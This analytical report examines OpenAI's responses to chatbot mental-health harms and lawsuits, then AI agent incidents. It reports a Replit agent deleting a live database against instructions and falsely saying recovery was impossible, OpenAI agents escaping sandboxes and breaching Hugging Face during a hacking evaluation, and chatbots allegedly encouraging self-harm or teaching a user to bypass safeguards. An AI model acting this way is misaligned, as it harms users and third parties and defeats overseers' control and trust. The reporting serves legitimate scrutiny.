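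*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the transcripts of 19 users with relatively severe delusions and found that users and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs. It could not prove cause and effect, because inducing such an episode to study it would be unethical.

Some newer models resist the problem. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested models with the same mention of self-harm in an ordinary conversation and in one shaped by a delusion. In the delusional version, several small public models stopped offering help and treated the statement as meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever did. Moore and colleagues also found a large improvement on one measure, with delusion-related behaviour falling from about 50% of replies in GPT-4o to about 16% in the later GPT-5.4. So the weakness is common, but a company can reduce it considerably with better training.

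### How much the August post conceded

OpenAI deserves some credit for the post. It blamed its own safeguards rather than users, whereas Microsoft and Musk had said that users provoked or tricked their chatbots. It also gave an example that any parent could understand, and later research largely supported it.

In its May post on flattery, OpenAI described a decision it had made and called it wrong. In August, it wrote that safety training "may degrade", but did not mention deciding to let conversations run for months or choosing how well to test them. The Raine family, by contrast, alleges in its complaint that the death was "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design.

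OpenAI also wrote that it had learned about the weakness "over time", without giving a date. Thirty months earlier, Microsoft had blamed long sessions for the behaviour of a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, and had capped them within days. OpenAI may have known by 2024 that its safeguards faded and accepted the risk that its August post describes, or it may have found out only in the summer of 2025, which would mean it had not tested for a problem that its closest partner had publicly disclosed.

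Copying Microsoft's cap on conversation length would have had drawbacks. A programmer may need a long conversation, and ending one abruptly could hurt somebody in crisis. Research on persona drift suggests that a universal limit would mostly inconvenience people at little risk. ChatGPT suggested a break during very long sessions, but that leaves the decision to the user, who may not be well enough to make it.

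The phrase "common, short exchanges" also makes the product sound safer than it was for users in distress. Lonely or desperate people are more likely than most to talk to a chatbot for hours, so a safeguard that works best in short exchanges may be least effective for the people it is meant to protect.

### OpenAI's fixes and its test results

OpenAI followed the post with a series of changes. On 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month and said ChatGPT would soon pass conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering. On 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

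In May 2026, OpenAI turned to risks that build up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledged that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to take those signs into account. It had also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about serious warning signs in earlier chats, so that ChatGPT can consider them when the user opens a new conversation.

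The company reported these gains in its internal tests:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not give the rates it started from. If the rate of safe responses in long conversations about suicide rose by half, it was at most 67% before, since it cannot exceed 100%, and the earlier system failed at least a third of these tests. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, the earlier system failed at least half.

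That can be consistent with OpenAI's claim, less than seven months earlier, of over 95% reliability in long conversations, though the two seem to conflict. OpenAI used different tests and chose hard cases for both. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warned in October that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. The 95% figure does not represent ordinary use either, so parents cannot learn from either figure how often ChatGPT fails teenagers. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because OpenAI has not released the conversations.

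### The arithmetic of "extremely rare"

The October 2025 post also gave OpenAI's first public estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare" and reported them as percentages. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Readers could use that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

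| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The percentage and the count are both accurate, though a company that wants to reassure people will prefer the percentage and a critic the count.

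The estimates cover what people wrote to ChatGPT, not how often it harmed them. Most of these people may have been ill or suicidal before they opened it, and some may have received a helpful answer. Windows Central also wrongly described the 560,000 as people "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help". A person with signs of mania may be asking for help with a business plan.

The rows also overlap, as OpenAI pointed out, so they can't be added together. Small errors matter a great deal because the cases are so rare. If 400,000 people really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system found all of them but wrongly flagged one in 5,000 of everyone else, the false alarms would add about 160,000 people and bring the total to 560,000. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI said that its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

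Estimating harm would require knowing how often ChatGPT gave these people a bad answer and how often the answer made a difference. OpenAI published neither figure. It did report that its newest model gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company selected those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would not give a reliable estimate of dangerous replies per week.

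Even a very low failure rate would leave many people at risk. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to only one in 1,000 of the users who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1,200 people in a single week. "Extremely rare" describes people in crisis as a share of all ChatGPT users. It does not measure how well the safeguards work for people in crisis, which depends on how often ChatGPT gives them harmful answers.

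### Why OpenAI did not call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to police. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that about a dozen employees had debated the account after the attacker described scenes of gun violence over several days, and that some had urged their leaders to alert police (The Straits Times, *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, 2026).

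OpenAI said the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account had not met its threshold for a referral to police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) quotes that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company added that unannounced police visits can distress people and that referrals raise privacy concerns.

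OpenAI had stated this rule before the shooting. Its August 2025 post said that the company might tell police about an "imminent threat" to others, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for privacy. The privacy argument has some force, because a system that screens hundreds of millions of users for potential killers will flag many novelists and angry teenagers, and few people would want a police visit over a short story. In this case, though, human reviewers had already looked at the account and found it bad enough to ban.

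The decision not to refer the account to police was a matter of judgment, because OpenAI had set the threshold it cited. On 26 February its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She also disclosed that the attacker had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

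O'Leary promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds. She dated the new criteria only to "several months ago", and Global News got no answer when it asked exactly when they took effect. The date matters because if OpenAI loosened its rules in the autumn of 2025, it had time before the attack to review accounts it had already banned for violence. Solomon later said the company would review its old cases, but a spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

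OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) described the flexible criteria to the general public and added that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations. The company had said the same about suicide risk eight months earlier.

Plaintiffs in lawsuits filed since then dispute that the threshold was the real reason. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by a veteran political strategist, rejected advice to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, the company's explanation was false, not merely incomplete. Internal messages could probably settle the matter. British Columbia has also sued in California over the failure to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*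 (2026).

The threshold also explains only what OpenAI's staff did. In September 2026 an American journalist published some of the attacker's conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he was still waiting for answers from the company. If he is right, OpenAI also has to explain the chatbot's replies.

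### Bowen Wan and the discontinued model

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. After Amazon told her in late 2025 that she would lose her job, she worried that her seizure medication was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from the drug over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She died on or about 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026).

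The *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had expressed concern at least 158 times about reducing the drug. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026) reports that the chatbot told her "absolutely not to worry". The complaint says that Wan was sending over 1,500 messages a week by 2025, so OpenAI could have cited long conversations as an explanation. Instead, it said that the case involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. It also called the case "incredibly heartbreaking".

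The explanation that Wan used an old version is true, but the dates make it much weaker. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default the previous August, so GPT-4o was already an older model when she asked about her medication in January, but OpenAI was still offering it to her. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, the day after she died. The explanation can reassure current users that they face less danger, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI should have offered the model to Wan.

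A newer model is not guaranteed to be safe. In August 2025, OpenAI promoted GPT-5 as a clear improvement on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. In October, it reported that the August version of GPT-5 had given the desired response in only 27% of a new set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the updated version. OpenAI had built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low score was likely. Still, it found many failures in its current model two months after launch, so it should be careful about presenting newer models as safe.

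Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stressed that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. But in January 2026, the month Wan asked about reducing her medication, the company launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space for medical questions, with the same caution. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

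OpenAI's public rulebook for its models includes a rule against reproducing copyrighted text that no user can override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. Lawyers for Bowen's parents argue in their complaint that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. A stricter rule might not have saved her, because a model may not follow its written rules after thousands of messages. OpenAI had not answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on it, and no judge has ruled on the allegations.

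OpenAI had evidence that GPT-4o was the weaker model. In October 2025, more than three months before Wan's death, it reported that clinicians had found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. The comparison did not cover conversations about epilepsy drugs, but it gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw GPT-4o sooner or to explain why it was keeping it.

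## OpenAI's court defence in the Raine case

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Three months later, in response to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user, it put much of the blame on him, telling a California court that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use.

### The family's complaint

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint, he had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

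Adam Raine's parents allege that the chatbot told him his suicidal thoughts were valid and, from early 2025, gave him information about methods. They say it also helped him write a suicide note and discouraged him from leaving a sign of his plans where his family would see it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes a message the chatbot allegedly wrote to him: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

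The family is suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). To prove negligence, the parents must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so this claim focuses on ChatGPT's design rather than the company's conduct. The parents say, for example, that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

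The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. The update that OpenAI withdrew in late April over flattery cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because it came out about two weeks after he died. The family's case therefore concerns earlier versions of the model, which OpenAI had not withdrawn.

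### What OpenAI argued in November 2025

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November, arguing mainly that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and that a "full reading of his chat history" would show this. It said Adam had told the chatbot about "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, which began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

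That history, if accurate, is relevant to the cause of Adam's death but doesn't settle it. A California jury generally asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and a death can have several substantial factors. The history would help OpenAI most if it persuaded jurors that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT. American courts have also often treated suicide as a voluntary act that relieves others of responsibility, though with exceptions. But the family could use the same history to argue that ChatGPT had been told Adam was vulnerable.

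OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company added that in his last weeks Adam told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

The significance of the 100 referrals depends on how many messages Raine and ChatGPT exchanged, when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote after them. A record with 100 good replies and a few terrible ones would fit both the weakness OpenAI had described in August and the family's complaint.

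OpenAI next argued that Adam had deliberately got around the safeguards by disguising his intentions. It gave this jailbreak explanation a contractual basis by citing a term under which users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). The two sides seem to agree on part of this, since the parents' own lawsuit also describes him getting past the safeguards (heise online, *OpenAI*).

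By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so the conversations contained plenty of signs of danger. After so many signs, a disguised request should have been less convincing. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT judged such requests largely in isolation, but that would concede a weakness in the product. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to take earlier signs of distress into account.

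OpenAI cited two more terms, which required Adam to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and prohibited anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm. It also pointed to an FAQ page that warns users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it independently.

That warning protects people from false information, such as an invented legal citation, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him information he could act on. Checking whether the information was correct would not have made him safer. OpenAI also asked the court to credit it for ChatGPT's advice to seek help, even though the warning applied to that advice too.

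Finally, OpenAI invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, such as a user's post on a forum. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so OpenAI would have to argue that they count as somebody else's content, or that the lawsuit is really about publishing. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says that courts in social media cases have separated claims about publishing other people's content, which Section 230 bars, from claims about a platform's own design and warnings. The Raines' complaint focuses on design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) considers it "highly unlikely" that Section 230 will protect AI companies.

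### Why the answer reads like a list

In the sentence that drew the most attention, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". PC Gamer called it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defence on a breach of the terms of service.

Lawyers would find the wording less surprising, because a defendant in California generally has to plead its affirmative defences in its answer and can lose any it leaves out. Judges often allow later amendments, but a careful lawyer will not count on that when adding a defence takes one more sentence.

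Most of the phrases in OpenAI's sentence serve a legal purpose, so the sentence is poor evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed about the death. OpenAI begins with "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", which lets it blame misuse of ChatGPT without admitting that ChatGPT played any part. It then says that Adam's conduct caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", which lets it argue that it owes nothing or, failing that, that it owes less. "Unforeseeable use" matches a requirement of the product misuse defence.

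Parts of OpenAI's answer went beyond what legal caution required. A defendant can usually preserve its position with a short denial and a list of defences, but OpenAI also gave its own version of Adam's last months, with excerpts from his chats. No rule obliged it to stress his earlier suicidal thoughts or count the times ChatGPT referred him to help, so those passages are better evidence of the story it wanted the court and the press to hear.

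### When misuse excuses a manufacturer

Under California law, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that someone misused its product in a way so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that makes kitchen chairs, for example, should expect people to stand on them even if a label warns against it, but it doesn't have to expect people to ride them down a ski slope.

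A breach of the terms of use is therefore not enough for this defence. OpenAI would have to show that it could not reasonably have foreseen what Adam did. The terms it cites make that harder, because a company that bans the use of its chatbot for self-harm has evidently considered the possibility. So do the referrals, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to users who mention suicide.

OpenAI's public statements are also awkward for its defence. In May 2025 it wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and in August it discussed people who turned to ChatGPT in acute crises. Four weeks before filing its answer, it published the estimate implying that over a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning.

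All three statements came after Adam's death, so they do not prove what OpenAI could foresee while he was alive. OpenAI might say it learned only in the summer of 2025 how common such conversations were, but the defence depends on what a company could reasonably have expected, whether or not it had counted them. The ban on self-harm use and the training to suggest hotlines are stronger evidence because they were already in place while Adam was using ChatGPT.

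The rule about minors has the same problem. In the motion behind San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), lawyers for other families cited Pew Research surveys, including a finding that the share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled since 2023. Pew published that finding before Adam died, and he had also started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI classified its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that a 16-year-old would use it and might not ask his parents.

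The bypassing argument is OpenAI's strongest. A company cannot anticipate every trick, and an elaborate enough attack might count as extraordinary. But disguising the purpose of a question is not elaborate, and OpenAI banned bypassing safeguards in its terms because it expected people to try. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists foreseeable misuse, warnings, safeguards and alternative designs among the things that product liability law already considers when it evaluates a design. If ChatGPT's safeguards were easy for a teenager to evade, the family can argue that this is a defect.

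### What shared fault would change

OpenAI has a better chance with a defence of shared fault, which California calls comparative fault. A jury can divide responsibility between the parties by percentage, and the plaintiff's award falls accordingly. If jurors valued the family's loss at $10 million and found Adam 30% responsible and OpenAI 70%, OpenAI would owe $7 million.

For this purpose, OpenAI would have to show that Adam failed to take reasonable care for his own safety and that this contributed to his death, but not that his conduct was unforeseeable. A breach of the terms could count as evidence, but jurors would compare him with a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience. They might find it hard to apply that standard to a suicidal boy, and many would probably hesitate to assign him a large share of the fault.

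Jurors can also assign shares of fault to people who are not being sued, which can reduce what a defendant owes for harms such as the loss of companionship. OpenAI may have said that Adam had reached out to people he trusted as background, or it may be preparing to argue that others failed to respond.

On the facts reported so far, the terms-violation explanation is weak as a complete defence but moderately useful for reducing damages. Much of the press coverage presented it as OpenAI's reason for owing nothing. OpenAI did claim that with the words "in whole", but its "in part" claim has a more realistic chance under the law.

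### The blog post published the same day

OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) on the day it filed its answer to the lawsuit. It offered the Raine family its "deepest sympathies" and promised to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect. It said the answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", and that the family's complaint had quoted selective portions of his chats that needed more context.

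OpenAI's post does not mention misuse, the terms of use or bypassed safeguards. It told readers that OpenAI was sorry and wanted the court to have the full picture, while OpenAI argued in its court filing that Adam's improper use had caused or contributed to his death. The two documents don't contradict each other, because the post never says who was responsible, but the post omits the argument most likely to offend the public.

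OpenAI also wrote that "we are required to respond" to the allegations. It had to file a response, but it chose which facts to include. Benoit warned organisations against giving contradictory messages to different audiences, and OpenAI's approach carried a milder form of that risk. Reporters found the sentence about misuse within hours and made it the headline.

OpenAI submitted the chat transcripts to the court under seal and said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. A dead teenager's private messages deserve protection, and publishing descriptions of suicide methods could endanger other people. But the seal also prevented outsiders from checking OpenAI's claim about the "full reading" of his chats.

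In an update on 17 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the Raines had decided to keep only selected parts of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what should become public. The family's choice weakens the privacy argument for secrecy, since Adam's parents have the strongest claim to speak for his privacy. It also suggests that they did not fear the context OpenAI had in mind, though they too could choose which parts to keep sealed.

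### The family's reply

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". He found it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking its terms by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", and said the company had ignored the "damning facts" in the family's case.

The family alleges that those facts include changes OpenAI made to its models' instructions before Adam died, which had once told the models to refuse conversations about self-harm and later told them to stay in such conversations. If so, the charge that Adam broke OpenAI's rules for users by talking to ChatGPT about suicide is much weaker, because OpenAI had designed the chatbot to continue those conversations.

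Outsiders can check part of this, because OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models' behaviour. Comparing the versions shows how the wording changed, but not why OpenAI changed it or how far the changes affected the replies Adam received. OpenAI could have had an innocent reason for such a change, since a chatbot that abruptly ends the conversation may hurt a person in crisis. Requiring a model to keep listening is different from permitting it to help with a suicide plan, and the family needs evidence that OpenAI's changes led to that kind of help.

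A reader with the complete transcripts could also count the referrals, see how Adam got past the safeguards and read ChatGPT's replies when he mentioned his family. The transcripts could not show what would have happened without ChatGPT. The best evidence about OpenAI's testing before it released GPT-4o would be internal records and sworn testimony.

### The coordinated cases in California

On 6 November 2025, while OpenAI was preparing its answer in the Raine case, two legal groups filed seven more suits against it on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that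 ChatGPT intensified his delusions about her (Fortune, 2025).

On 3 February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 such cases, including the Raines', into a single coordinated proceeding. This allows one judge to manage the evidence and decide the legal questions the cases share. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Under the San Francisco Superior Court's order, the cases would pause until a new judge took them over.

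The pause presumably set the Raines back more than the other plaintiffs, because they had sued first and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. Coordination spared OpenAI the expense of fighting the same questions in several counties, but one bad ruling could affect every case. That month, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that lawyers planned to file more cases, and it asked readers to "reserve judgment".

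Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by 1 December the proceeding contained 33 lawsuits and was before Judge Ethan Schulman. The article described a dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product, which comes before any argument about misuse. OpenAI says it is a service. If the judge agrees, the strict liability claims fail and OpenAI will not need the product misuse defence against them. The families could still argue negligence, which would involve what OpenAI could foresee and how far Adam was at fault.

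California's courts have not treated this question consistently. In 2023, according to National Law Review, a state court decided that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court examined each disputed feature separately. The Garcia case against Character.AI has not resolved the question either. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* says the judge treated the chatbot as a product for purposes of the claims, but Mondaq says the question was still open when the parties settled.

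In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a related suit by the estate of Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. OpenAI had said the suit duplicated the case over his mother's death. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes Seeborg as finding that the two cases raised different enough questions to continue side by side. His decision did not concern misuse, shared fault or the terms of use.

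### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, the first of nine states to do so by mid-October. Its claims include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. The state says the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages and that parental controls work only if families choose to link their accounts. These allegations are relevant to OpenAI's defence based on its terms of use because they imply that the company required parental permission without confirming that anyone had given it.

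OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that one claim about children's data depended on federal law. Florida called this "preposterous" and accused the company of wanting to delay the case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The two sides therefore spent the first months of the case disputing which court should hear it.

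Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each state filed in its own courts, but they used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when it had reason to know they were not. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

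A user's breach of the terms is a weak defence against the states' suits, which concern whether OpenAI misled people. A parent who believed a false claim about safety was misled regardless of what their child later typed. The terms might even help the states. If OpenAI gave its app an age rating of 12 or 13 while its lawyers relied on rules that few parents read, a court could ask whether a family was more likely to notice the rating or the rules.

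OpenAI could respond that it disclosed the limits of its safeguards, most openly in August 2025. That would be a good point about later users, but it would not defend the safety claims OpenAI made before then.

### The terms argument since November 2025

OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn the terms argument from the Raine case. It has left the argument out of its public posts about the litigation, including its February 2026 post, and reports of its later court filings describe other defences.

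In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley (2026), *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, and later reports on the related cases). In October it added that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it asked the court again to dismiss the amended claims. Bond reported that in September OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the first seven Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that British Columbia would be a better place to hear them.

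OpenAI may have left the misuse argument out of these filings for legal reasons rather than because it was embarrassing. The filings were all motions to dismiss, which leave disputes about the facts for later. Whether a user misused ChatGPT is a question of fact, so OpenAI would normally raise it in an answer to the complaint. In the case about a shooting, the victims had not used ChatGPT to plan it, so OpenAI can't accuse them of breaking its terms and blames the gunman's crime instead.

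The adult suicide cases will be a better test of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI cannot say that a 48-year-old needed a parent's permission, but it can still argue that the user broke its bans on self-harm use and on bypassing safeguards. Eleven days before OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit, the lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated wrote that they expected it to use the same defences in every case.

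The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, would test the argument most directly. Focal News reports that Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, when he was about 12, and that his father alleges it romanticised death after Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could cite the same terms against Mathias as it did against Adam. But it would have to argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen another teenager's conversations about suicide, even though Mathias died a year after Adam. By then, OpenAI had published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, introduced parental controls and read the Raines' complaint.

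## AI laboratories on agents that entered real systems, 2025–2026

Since July 2025, developers have blamed agent incidents on missing safeguards, models that cheat on tests, and a contractor that connected a test to the internet by mistake. OpenAI could blame Adam Raine because he had typed the messages that ChatGPT answered, but there is no such user when an agent breaks into a company's computers during a test.

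### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. Lemkin said he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate customers' live databases from the ones its agent used for development.

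Masad treated the agent's access, which Replit controlled, as the fault, rather than blaming Lemkin for trusting a new tool with live data. Without access to a database, an agent can't delete it even if its reasoning goes wrong.

The agent gave a different explanation, which reporters widely quoted. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

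An agent writes a confession like this the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text in front of it. That text usually includes the commands it has run, so the agent can often describe correctly what it did. But the text contains no record of the computation that produced each command. A model that has learned from human writing tends to answer an angry customer as a person might, and people who destroy something by accident often say they panicked. If Lemkin had asked the agent whether it had misread his instructions, it might have agreed with that too.

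Notes that an agent writes before it acts are better evidence. Many models work through a problem in a running text called a chain of thought, and each action continues from that text. The notes can still omit or misstate a cause, but investigators can compare them with what the agent did next. Most of what outsiders know about the motives behind the Hugging Face break-in comes from such notes.

### Hugging Face and an attacker it could not name

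On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police but did not know who was behind it. It suspected that the agents ran on either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open model.

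OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving on OpenAI's own network. On 20 July the two companies compared what they had found, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) titled its first statement about the incident *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which presents the company whose agents attacked and the company they attacked as partners. OpenAI said its models had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. It wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had entered Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions.

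OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". Its staff did find the activity on OpenAI's network themselves, but by then Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion into its own network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' part in the attack until a week after it happened.

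OpenAI named two models in its statement, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Customers would find that more reassuring, since "pre-release" suggests a product planned for release.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, helped ease tensions. He said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police. Few victims in the chatbot cases spoke so generously of the company involved. But Hugging Face had a continuing business relationship with OpenAI, which had just given it access to restricted cybersecurity tools.

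### The warnings that OpenAI recorded

OpenAI published a longer account on 26 August, in a blog post and in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company had meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. But the agents all downloaded software through the same internal server, and in May, during training, some began leaving notes for each other there. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

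| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders handling July's incident were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
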